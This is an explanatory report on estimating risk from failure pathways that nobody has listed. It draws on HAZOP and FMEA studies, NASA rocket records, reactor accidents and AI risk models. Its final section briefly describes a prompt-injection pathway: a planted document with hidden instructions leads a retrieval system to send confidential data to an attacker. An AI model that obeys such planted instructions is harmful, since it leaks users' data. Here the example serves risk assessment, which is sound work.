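A fairer test compares a list with incidents its authors had not seen. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. They judged which of the contributing causes HAZOP and three other methods would have identified. The overall share was 55%, with 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for causes involving management and information. These figures may well be too high, because the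 evaluators already knew what had gone wrong, and seeing that a guide word could have led to a cause is easier than thinking of the cause. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) report in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that studies made with hindsight commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

Hospital teams that list possible failures mostly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through a process step by step and ask how each step could fail. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the lists of two teams that had studied the use of two antibiotics against the hospitals' incident records. The lists covered 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The incidents had happened in the three years before the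 analysis, so the teams had overlooked a recurring problem in their own hospitals.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) compared a list of 36 failure modes with 38 incidents reported in lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. The list covered 25 of the incidents. Nine of the 13 unpredicted incidents were delays or problems with appointment times, which a team worried about radiation doses might reasonably ignore. Another was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

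If the reported incidents are a fair sample, the share of them that a list covers estimates its completeness factor, because frequent pathways produce more incidents. The two hospital studies then give about 0.59 and 0.66, though with so few incidents either could easily be off by 15 or 20 percentage points. These estimates are for everyday mishaps, and the factor for catastrophes could be higher, because teams concentrate on the worst outcomes, or lower, because teams have less experience of them.

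Suokas's *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* compared parallel HAZOP studies of the same systems and attributed many omissions to the procedure, which works more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm. A team uses guide words to decide where to look, but someone still has to recognise the danger. Software can apply every guide word to every pipe, but Pasman and Rogers report that evaluators judged only 10% to 30% of the scenarios from one such program correct and useful. Developers of other programs claim much better results.

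Other omissions are deliberate. *Reducing unknown risk* (Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues, 2020) describes how chemical companies often use the worst accident in a group to represent all the others, which hides smaller and more likely accidents. Some companies look only for single failures, or recognise a scenario and then dismiss it as too unlikely to be worth the expense. These pathways count as unlisted if the test is whether the model gave them any probability, even though somebody had thought of them.

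Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP, fault trees and other older tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete, especially for systems that depend heavily on computers. The low score for management and information causes in the Finnish study fits her argument. It is harder to show that STPA does better. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) includes one study that applied both FMEA and STPA to the same kind of treatment. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. But one failure mode may cover many causal scenarios, so the larger number doesn't prove that STPA found more pathways. Someone would have to check both lists against later incidents to find out whether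 it did.

### Two teams, two lists

When no incidents are available, analysts can at least check whether independent teams identify the same risks. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each workshop had five members of staff, matched by profession. One group spent two hours on structured "what if" questions and identified 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and identified 72. Only about a quarter of the risks on either list had a full match on the other, and about a fifth more had a partial match. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious, the "what if" group fully matched none and missed seven altogether.

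Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk includes the list of scenarios, so two methods that find different scenarios give the same clinic two different risks. In *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) revised the definition to treat every list as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios that doesn't depend on the method. They thought the differences between methods were conceptually awkward but not a practical problem. They clearly were a practical problem for the clinic, because a manager who had paid for only the shorter workshop would never have heard of several of the most serious risks. The revised definition gives no way to measure how close a list comes to the true set.

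Teams agree much better about some systems. In Lauridsen and colleagues' study, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. The teams disagreed far more about frequencies. For a break in the connection between an ammonia ship and the unloading arm, estimates ranged from about four in a million to nearly six in a thousand a year, a 1,400-fold difference. For a familiar kind of plant, then, estimating frequencies may be a bigger problem than identifying hazards. But the teams worked from the same documents and common assumptions, and the project's scope excluded a detailed study of human and managerial factors. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that teams can find the kind of cause that was hardest to identify in the Finnish study.

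### What counts as comprehensive

Engineers who plan underground repositories for nuclear waste must consider what could go wrong over as much as a million years. They can't list everything, so they aim for a "comprehensive" list instead of a complete one. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, reviewed 14 assessments from nine countries and found no agreement on what "comprehensive" means. A comprehensive list would include whatever is needed to judge conclusively whether the repository is safe. Assessments often say that they must cover all "relevant" scenarios, but that leaves open whether a scenario is relevant because it is likely, because it would be harmful, or for some other reason.

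Tosoni and colleagues suggest a more precise test, in which a set of scenarios is comprehensive if it covers every case where the repository misses a performance target. Engineers set these targets for each barrier around the waste. For example, the density of the buffer material around the canisters should stay between 1,800 and 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre. Analysts could then search backwards from each missed target for anything that might cause it. This is a better goal than "everything relevant", but it works only if the targets cover every way the waste could escape and the analysts know which factors affect each target.

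The search for those factors can miss some, because experts tend to name the ones they know best and may drop an idea to fit in with the group. Repeating the workshop with more people may not help much, because many common workshop methods favour consensus over diversity. Tosoni and colleagues conclude that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell whether an important factor is missing.

Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, finds it odd that people call completeness impossible, since any decent method has a test of relative completeness. A HAZOP team, for example, can check that it has applied every guide word to every section of the drawing. This is a useful way to confirm that the team finished the job, but it can't reveal anything missing from the drawing. Both groups at the warfarin service worked from the same diagram of tasks, which showed only work under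 the service's direct control. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, and those risks were largely absent from both groups' lists.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Analysts can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many pathways are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags.

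Suppose one team lists 30 pathways out of a laboratory and another lists 24, with 18 in common. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the pathways that exist, its 24 pathways are 60% of the total, so the total is 40:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40.

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 pathways, which leaves an estimated four that neither found.

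*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied the formula to two contractors competing to supply equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Halfway through the assessment, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, not counting those for optional features that the ministry later dropped. That gives an estimated total of 67.5. By the end they had listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of just under 47. Between them they had found 46 different hazards, so their combined list looked almost complete.

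The final estimate calls for caution, though, because it was lower than the 56 different hazards already on the two lists at the halfway point. Designs had changed, and a different auditor had matched the hazards the second time. The result depends on how the auditor counts, since one contractor's "human error" might correspond to three separate entries on the other's list. The warfarin study's estimate also depends on the counting method. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the two groups had found about 110. Counting partial matches in full would lower the total to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to nearly 260.

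The formula also assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a pathway that the first team found than one it missed. In practice, both teams find the obvious ones. Suppose there are really 60 pathways, of which 20 are obvious and 40 obscure, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any obvious pathway and a 15% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 24, with about 17 in common. The formula gives a total of 34. The teams have found 31 between them and believe that about three are missing, when the true number is 29. In general,

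estimated total / true total ≈ (average chance for team 1 × average chance for team 2) / average chance that both find a pathway.

If the same pathways are hard for both teams, the denominator is larger than the numerator, and the estimate is too low.

The extreme case is a pathway that neither team could have found. If both teams use a diagram that ends at the laboratory fence, there could be 20 or 200 more pathways beyond it, and the lists, the overlap and the estimate would be the same. At the warfarin service, neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although staff there take blood samples. The estimate of 190 can't account for such omissions.

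Teams with different training, methods and diagrams should share fewer blind spots. But if they divide the work, so that one studies drains and the other studies staff, their findings overlap less and the estimate becomes too high. Software engineers use capture-recapture to help decide when to stop inspecting a document for defects, and they can sometimes check the estimate by counting the defects later. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* that few studies had made this check, and nobody can make it for a catastrophe that has never happened.

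A good estimate of the number of missing pathways would still not give the "other" branch a probability. In the example with 40 pathways, the four missing ones are a tenth of the total but could carry almost none of the risk or nearly all of it. The Good-Turing estimate, which uses how often events have occurred, comes closer to a probability. Comparing two teams' lists is most useful as a warning. If two capable teams produce lists that barely overlap, there are probably many more pathways to find. Nearly identical lists could mean that the teams think alike or that they have found almost everything.

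### Red teams and war games

Most findings about weaknesses in nuclear command systems are secret, so the public knows of only a few. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described one in the New York Times in 2017, based on interviews with military officials. In the mid-1990s, the Pentagon discovered that outsiders might be able to take control of a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would confirm any unexpected order through a second source. In 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly an hour. The cause was a badly installed circuit card, but according to Blair, the investigations that followed found that a cyberattack could disable the missiles. Investigators were therefore still finding serious weaknesses fifteen years after the first discovery, and they made this search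 only because of an accident.

Exercises can even create a pathway. In November 1979, data simulating a Soviet missile attack appeared on the American warning system's live screens, and officers began to prepare a response before they recognised the mistake. The Air Force then set up a separate site for testing. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm by changing zeros in routine test messages to twos, which made screens show incoming missiles. The new site addressed the first pathway but not this closely related one, which also involved test data.

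The best-known exercise on biological attack is Dark Winter, held in June 2001. Former senior officials played the National Security Council responding to a terrorist smallpox attack. They ran short of vaccine and struggled with the unclear division of power between federal and state governments. That autumn, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators. Twenty-two people became ill and five died. Health officials at first saw little danger to postal workers, two of whom were among the dead. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a National Research Council committee later said that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

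Dark Winter was designed to test how a government would cope with one attack chosen in advance, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. The shortages and confused responsibilities it exposed would matter in many other outbreaks. But such an exercise finds weaknesses further along a pathway that somebody has already listed. If the Justice Department was right, the anthrax came from the country's own biodefence programme, and a team looking for new pathways would have had to consider its own colleagues as possible attackers.

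Unlike HAZOP teams, red teams have to consider an attacker, whether a terrorist group or an AI system, that may pick the one pathway left unguarded. Blocking nine pathways out of ten may therefore reduce the risk by much less than 90%. A biological red team also has good reason to keep its list secret. Outsiders then can't compare it with a list of their own, so they can't even estimate how many pathways both have missed.

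## What do past surprises say about the size of the gap?

An analyst who can't name the missing pathways may still be able to estimate their risk by checking how far earlier models underestimated the risk of similar systems. NASA has unusually good data for this because rockets fail often enough for analysts to count the failures, and because engineers went back after two fatal Space Shuttle accidents and worked out how dangerous the earlier flights had been.

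### The Shuttle with and without hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) calculates the probability of losing the crew on a series of past Shuttle flights. Hamlin took the most complete risk model of the Shuttle, which analysts built after Columbia broke up on its way home in 2003, and adjusted it to match the Shuttle's design at each flight. The probability for the first flight, in 1981, was about one in 12.

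*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) used these results to estimate what a thorough analysis would have found if neither accident had happened. For the first flight, it replaced the probabilities of two scenarios with the much lower values that analysts had calculated for the Shuttle's final design. The scenarios were debris hitting the Shuttle during ascent, which doomed Columbia, and the failure of a solid rocket motor, which destroyed Challenger in 1986. This reduced the total estimated risk for that flight from one in 12 to one in 42.

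The first figure divided by the second is the ratio of total risk to known risk. This ratio was about 3.5 for the first flight, about 5 just before the 25th flight (Challenger's last), and about 3 before the 87th.

These ratios come from what engineers learned about foam and rubber seals, because the flights alone could hardly have revealed the gap. If the risk per flight were a constant one in 12, the chance of exactly one loss in the first 25 flights would be 26%. At one in 42 it would be 33%, so the record up to Challenger is consistent with either figure.

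The ratio of 5 also assumes a careful analysis, which NASA did not always have. In 1982, a consulting firm relied on engineering judgment and put the risk between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, which is 80 to 800 times lower than the hindsight figure. A year later, another firm relied more on failure data and estimated one in 35, which was too low by a factor of only three.

In a longer version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues describe both accidents as "underappreciated rather than unknown". Engineers knew before Challenger that the seals could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the orbiter, but past successes had made them overconfident. Benjamin's edited list still gives each hazard a probability of roughly one in 1,000, so both pathways count as listed. The Shuttle's ratio of 5 therefore measures how much a good model might have underrated listed pathways.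 It provides almost no evidence about unlisted ones, so it does not imply a completeness factor of 0.2.

### Older rockets

Benjamin and colleagues had no risk models to rerun for the rockets of the 1950s and 1960s, so they used failure rates, measuring how many launches it took to accumulate ten failures. The first ten Atlas failures, for example, came within 19 launches, an initial rate of 53%. Benjamin and colleagues attributed the steep early fall in the failure rate mainly to engineers removing unknown and underappreciated causes. They extended the slower decline that followed back to the first launch and treated it as the known risk.

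For the Soviet Soyuz and its sister rocket Molniya, the two curves start at 72% and 7.3%, a ratio of about 10. The ratio is about 3 for Atlas and about 1 for Delta. Delta's designers had started from Thor, an existing rocket that had failed five times in its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

Nobody had listed the failure pathways for these rockets, so the ratios show how much more often a new rocket fails than a mature one. Some early failures probably had causes that every engineer knew about, such as a bad valve. The estimates also depend on the method, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that others have calculated quite different initial failure rates from the same data. A simpler comparison depends less on the method. Among rockets that first flew between 1957 and 1999, 28% of the first few launches failed, about four times the rate of roughly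 7% for all launches. This comparison also mixes unlisted causes with listed ones whose likelihood was underestimated.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how quickly the risk falls. They fitted the early record of each rocket with the same curve:

risk at flight n = initial risk × e^(−0.018n).

The risk halves after about 39 flights (ln 2 / 0.018). The proposed explanation is that engineers fixed each cause as soon as it appeared.

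The Shuttle's risk fell in steps, after accidents forced NASA to act, rather than along that smooth curve. On that curve, the risk would have fallen by about 36% over the first 25 flights, but Hamlin found no appreciable improvement in that time. The risk fell by about 40% after the redesign that followed Challenger and by about 35% after Columbia. Between those two drops, it rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, as regulators required, and more debris began to hit the orbiter.

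A forecast based on past rockets can also be too pessimistic. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) combined the improvement rates of earlier rockets with Falcon 9's record of 18 successes followed by one failure, and forecast that its reliability would reach only about 95% by the 40th flight. Falcon 9 has since flown hundreds of times with very few failures.

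### From ratios to margins

Benjamin and colleagues turned their ratios into a table of margins, which an analyst adds to the known risk of a new system before its first flight:

total risk = known risk × (1 + margin).

| Margin | Type of system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz after 125 flights |
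| About 1 | New, with little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, open management and no major new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure and cost at least level with safety, or significant time pressure and safety first | Atlas; the Shuttle with later improvements |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least level with safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle |
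| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond past experience, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soyuz |

If the laboratory's safety officer added a margin of 4 times her known risk of 1.69%, she would report a total risk of 8.45%. NASA's outside safety advisers recommended a margin of this kind in 2014, when they warned that the true risk of NASA's new Moon rocket could be well above the calculated risk.

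The table's margin for Delta is more cautious than the data require, since a measured ratio of 1 implies a margin of zero. Elsewhere the evidence is loose. Benjamin and colleagues point out that large NASA projects, from Apollo to the Webb telescope, cost three to five times their early estimates, and suggest that the same habits may lead people to underestimate safety risks. That is plausible, but managers also have an incentive to underestimate costs that is unrelated to missing pathways, because a cheap project is easier to get approved.

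Multiplying the known risk also assumes that the missing risk rises and falls with it. Benjamin and colleagues argue that it often does, because a good repair protects against more than the accident that prompted it. After Columbia, for example, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also revealed damage from tiny meteoroids. They concede that a narrow repair doesn't reduce the missing risk in this way. At the animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, the official risk estimate fell a thousandfold between two assessments. The allowance for missing risk given by a margin of 4 would have fallen just as much, although a pathway missing from both assessments might have been just as likely as before.

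The margins apply only to the result of a full risk analysis. They would be far too small for a model such as Hellman's, which deliberately covers a single kind of crisis.

### Reactor accidents

Reactors offer a better test, because WASH-1400 provides a dated list and a prediction. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents that melted a reactor core by the end of 2012: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years by then, so the rate was about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the WASH-1400 estimate of one per 20,000. Their upper figure of ten times the estimate comes from the first two accidents, which happened within about 4,000 reactor-years.

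Ending the period soon after an accident exaggerates the rate. When the period stops at the second event, the usual correction is to count one event instead of two, which lowers the figure from ten to five. The figure also depends on what counts as a melt.

| Count | Events | Reactor-years | Multiple of the WASH-1400 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accidents, to the end of 2012 | 3 | 15,080 | 4 |
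| The same three, with experience since then | 3 | 20,000 | 3 |
| Each melted Fukushima reactor counted separately | 5 | 15,080 | 6.6 |
| A broader definition of core damage | 8 | About 15,000 | More than 10 |

With only three events, a 90% interval for the first row is wide, running from about 1 to 10. WASH-1400 also covered only American designs. American commercial plants have had one major melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least one by now was about one in five. So the American record doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, although the world record suggests that it was too low for reactors in general.

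Some predictions are lower, which makes the gap much larger. Japanese utilities now estimate that some of their older reactors would have between one and ten core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, counting only accidents that start inside the plant. The actual worldwide rate is 15 to 150 times higher, partly because it includes accidents caused by floods and earthquakes and accidents at reactors of foreign design, which those estimates exclude.

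Later research suggests that accidents have become rarer. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* estimates that, with 388 reactors running, there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, or an average of one per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. The comparison with WASH-1400 is rough, because a core can melt without causing nearly that much damage.

Unlike the Shuttle accidents, some of these reactor accidents probably followed unlisted pathways. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. WASH-1400 did not account for the poor control-room instruments that misled operators at Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Counting only Fukushima, the accident rate is one in 15,000, close to what WASH-1400 predicted, so the whole gap between the predicted and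 observed rates comes from the other two accidents.

Their classification of Fukushima is doubtful. According to the National Academies, Japanese plants' risk studies covered only events that began inside the plant, so they left out tsunamis. Siu, Compton and other NRC staff (2016) note in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* that risk analysts had "generally discounted" external floods, even though floods had disrupted plants in France in 1999 and India in 2004. The hazard was familiar, but it was unlisted if the test is whether the plant's model gave it any probability. If all three accidents were unlisted, the record contains no listed accidents, and the ratio can't be calculated.

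Siu and colleagues also describe a part of the accident that a single-reactor model could not have included. Workers spent hours connecting a power supply vehicle to Unit 2. Minutes after it began to supply power, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the vehicle's equipment and cables.

### Precursors

Reactor meltdowns are rare, so counting them is a slow way to learn how often they happen. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after the Lewis committee urged it to make more use of operating experience. Its analysts take a real event, such as a pump failure during a loss of power, and use a risk model to calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. Adding these chances together and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the accident rate. For example, 20 events in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading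 to core damage, imply a rate of one in 50,000 per reactor-year.

The programme's first estimate, for 1969 to 1979, was roughly two to four severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or about 40 to 80 times the WASH-1400 figure. If that rate had continued worldwide, there would have been 30 to 60 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. Either the early estimate was much too high or reactors became much safer, and probably both.

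A precursor count covers far more events than an accident count, but it depends more on the models, because analysts calculate the rest of the pathway to an accident with a model that may be incomplete. The count also misses any events that analysts fail to notice. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. A year later, the Lewis committee still could not identify a clear precursor. Six months after that, nearly the same sequence melted about half of the core at Three Mile Island.

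### The chance that the next event is new

A count of events can also provide a probability for kinds of event that have not happened yet. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. It needs only the total number of events, N, and the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, n₁:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

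Suppose laboratories have recorded 20 escapes in 2,000 laboratory-years: nine through infected workers, five through air filters, three through mislabelled samples, and one each through a theft, a flood and a leaking drain. The last three are each the only escape of their kind, so three of the 20 escapes would have been new to someone who knew about the other 19. The estimated chance that the next escape will be of a new kind is 3 in 20, or 15%. At one escape per 100 laboratory-years, the estimated rate of escapes through unlisted pathways is 0.15% per laboratory per year.

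This also avoids the frozen-list problem, because a kind of escape that occurred once still counts as such after it is added to the list. But it requires deciding what counts as a "kind", and the false alarms collected by Baum and colleagues show how much depends on that choice. Their dataset includes 15, from a 1960 radar warning of Soviet missiles that was triggered by the rising moon to a mistaken missile alert in Hawaii in 2018.

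| How the 15 false alarms are sorted | Kinds observed | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| By immediate cause | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| By general type of cause | 5 | 1 | 7% |
| By the model's categories | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Sorted by immediate cause, every alarm is different. The moonrise, the training tape, the faulty chip and the Norwegian research rocket each occurred once. The middle row uses five broader types:

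- four failures of electronic equipment
- three natural effects that confused sensors (the moon, a solar storm and sunlight reflected from clouds)
- four real rockets, missiles or satellites
- three drills or exercises
- one warning signal from a compromised spy

The last row uses the categories in Baum and colleagues' model, which contain seven, three, three and two alarms.

The zero in the last row is too optimistic. With only 15 alarms, the rule of three would still allow a chance of up to about 20%. A false alarm caused by India's accidental missile launch would have fitted none of the four categories, though it would have belonged with the real rockets and missiles in the middle row. The estimate for all 60 incidents is also zero, because none of the model's 14 scenarios has exactly one incident. If the team had counted the crash in Greenland as an accident on foreign soil, one scenario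 would have had a single incident, and the estimate would have been one in 60. Adding the Palomares crash would have given that scenario a second incident and returned the estimate to zero.

The figure of 100% is also misleading because an unfamiliar cause is much less dangerous if the usual checks still catch it. Officers could reject the moonrise alarm without having seen one before. They had no other evidence of an attack, and the Soviet leader was visiting New York at the time.

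For a risk model, two events should count as the same kind if the same safeguards would stop them. A moonrise and a reflection from clouds might belong together if each causes a false alarm in one type of sensor that another type can expose. An event that caused false alarms in both types at once would count as a new kind, even if its immediate cause were a familiar computer chip. Analysts should settle these categories before counting, because otherwise they can choose ones that give almost any answer they want.

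### What these methods assume

All of these estimates need repeated trials. Of the 4,378 rocket launches between 1957 and 1999, 390 failed, and that many launches let analysts see how the failure rate changed. There has been no comparable series of nuclear wars or engineered pandemics, so analysts can count only earlier steps, such as false alarms and laboratory escapes, and must then judge how often such a step would lead to the catastrophe.

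People can also measure a surprise rate only from surprises they survive. An organisation can lose a rocket, find the cause and try again, but no one could do that after an event that ended civilisation. The surprises people survive may also be unrepresentative, if the safeguards that stopped them work less well against larger ones.

Benjamin and colleagues' curve relies on engineers correcting each fault as it appears. The Shuttle's early record shows that they may not, even when they have evidence of the fault. Good's formula has the opposite problem, because it treats each event as a random draw from an unchanging set of kinds. If corrections such as the Air Force's separate testing site succeed, old kinds of alarm become rarer and new kinds make up a larger share of the remaining alarms, so the formula's estimate is too low.

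A past surprise rate helps predict future surprises only if the future is enough like the past. Delta had a good start because it inherited parts and lessons from Thor. An analyst who used Delta's ratio for a rocket with a new type of engine would expect far too few surprises. The change of foam on the Shuttle shows that even a familiar system can change enough that its own record no longer applies.

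### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even when a catastrophe has never happened, the arguments that it is unlikely belong to a class with a long record of failure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this record to correct very small risk estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The estimate is then only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

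P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is unsound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound. If the catastrophe would have a one in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

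An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight. A missing pathway is a failure of the model, so the "other" branch covers only part of ¬A, the possibility that the argument fails.

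To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields.

| Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers retracted | About 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best | 0.1% to 1% |
| Wrong doses given in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% |
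| Spreadsheets with errors, in audits | About 88% |

None of these rates measures how often risk assessments go badly wrong. Many spreadsheet errors are harmless, and most of the flawed statistics involved rounding or copying. But a paper can be seriously wrong without anyone retracting it. The range supports a figure well above one in a billion, but it doesn't determine whether one in 1,000 or one in 20 is right for a particular report.

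Before the American particle collider RHIC opened in 2000, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A key study put the risk below two in a billion a year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected upper bound was one in a trillion a year, lower than the original, so the collider was apparently no more dangerous than its defenders had thought.

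That outcome illustrates the method's main weakness, which is that error rates help to estimate P(¬A) but not P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that the second number is usually harder to estimate. In the example above, lowering P(X|¬A) from one in 1,000 to one in a billion would bring the total back to one in a billion.

They try to avoid the difficulty by working backwards from the risk that people would accept. For the Large Hadron Collider, they suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given an unsound argument, would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume that it was, but they offered no good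 reason to think it was higher either. The calculation does show how much a claim of safety has to assume. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at a conference put the risk from the collider below one in 10⁴⁰. When an estimate is that low, essentially all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections, including that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate as raise it. They reply that when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. This is right for tiny estimates, but the method adds little to larger ones and would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

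Another objection is that every argument might be wrong, so no amount of work could make a risk acceptable. Their answer is to add independent arguments. The collider's safety report used three: black holes would evaporate, any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, and any that lasted and lost their charge would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But two arguments may rely on the same physics, just as the filter and the alarm share poor maintenance. If the second argument then fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000.

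Critics also say that the method would forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as dangerous, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it is weaker for a new technology when someone can describe a vaguely plausible mechanism for disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar objection, which it says matters less when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, as they are for AI.

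The method can be more useful when an earlier estimate provides a value for P(X|¬A), as it does for the Kansas laboratory. If there was a 10% chance that the 2012 assessment was unsound, and in that case the 2010 figure of 2.4% a year was about right, the combined risk would be 0.24% a year, roughly 110 times the official 0.0022%. Someone who thought the redesign had made the laboratory ten times safer, even if the 2012 assessment was unsound, would instead use 0.24% for P(X|¬A) and get about 0.026% a year, or 12 times the official estimate.

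## How do AI risk models handle pathways that nobody has listed?

Analysts of AI risk use the same fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks as reactor engineers, but they have no plant drawings and few accidents to count. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who had also worked on the false-alarm model of nuclear war, published an early fault tree in 2017. Its top event was a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect. They took the tree's structure from earlier writing and left the probabilities for later work. They focused on one route to superintelligence, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design.

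More recent risk models concern the general-purpose AI systems that companies now sell. The modelers know that their lists of pathways are incomplete, but none of the three main methods gives the missing pathways a probability.

### A taxonomy of system aspects

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the premise that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm. Instead, they ask assessors to work through a taxonomy of the "aspects" of an AI system, which has four top categories:

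- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, meaning the connections and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, the parts of the world where harm occurs, such as public institutions or people's health

A pathway starts in one of the first three categories and ends in the fourth. Below these categories, the taxonomy has four more levels, which narrow to individual hazards.

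Assessors imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from incompetence and harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects. These prompts serve much the same purpose as the guide words in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

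Assessors then trace pathways in both directions. Take a system that answers questions from a library of documents. Working forwards from its ability to add documents, an assessor might imagine an attacker planting one that contains hidden instructions. The system later retrieves it during a routine query, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Working backwards, the assessor would start from the leak and ask what could have caused it. Any cause found only this way shows a gap in the forward list. But the same people usually do both searches, so a pathway that they can't imagine will be missing from both.

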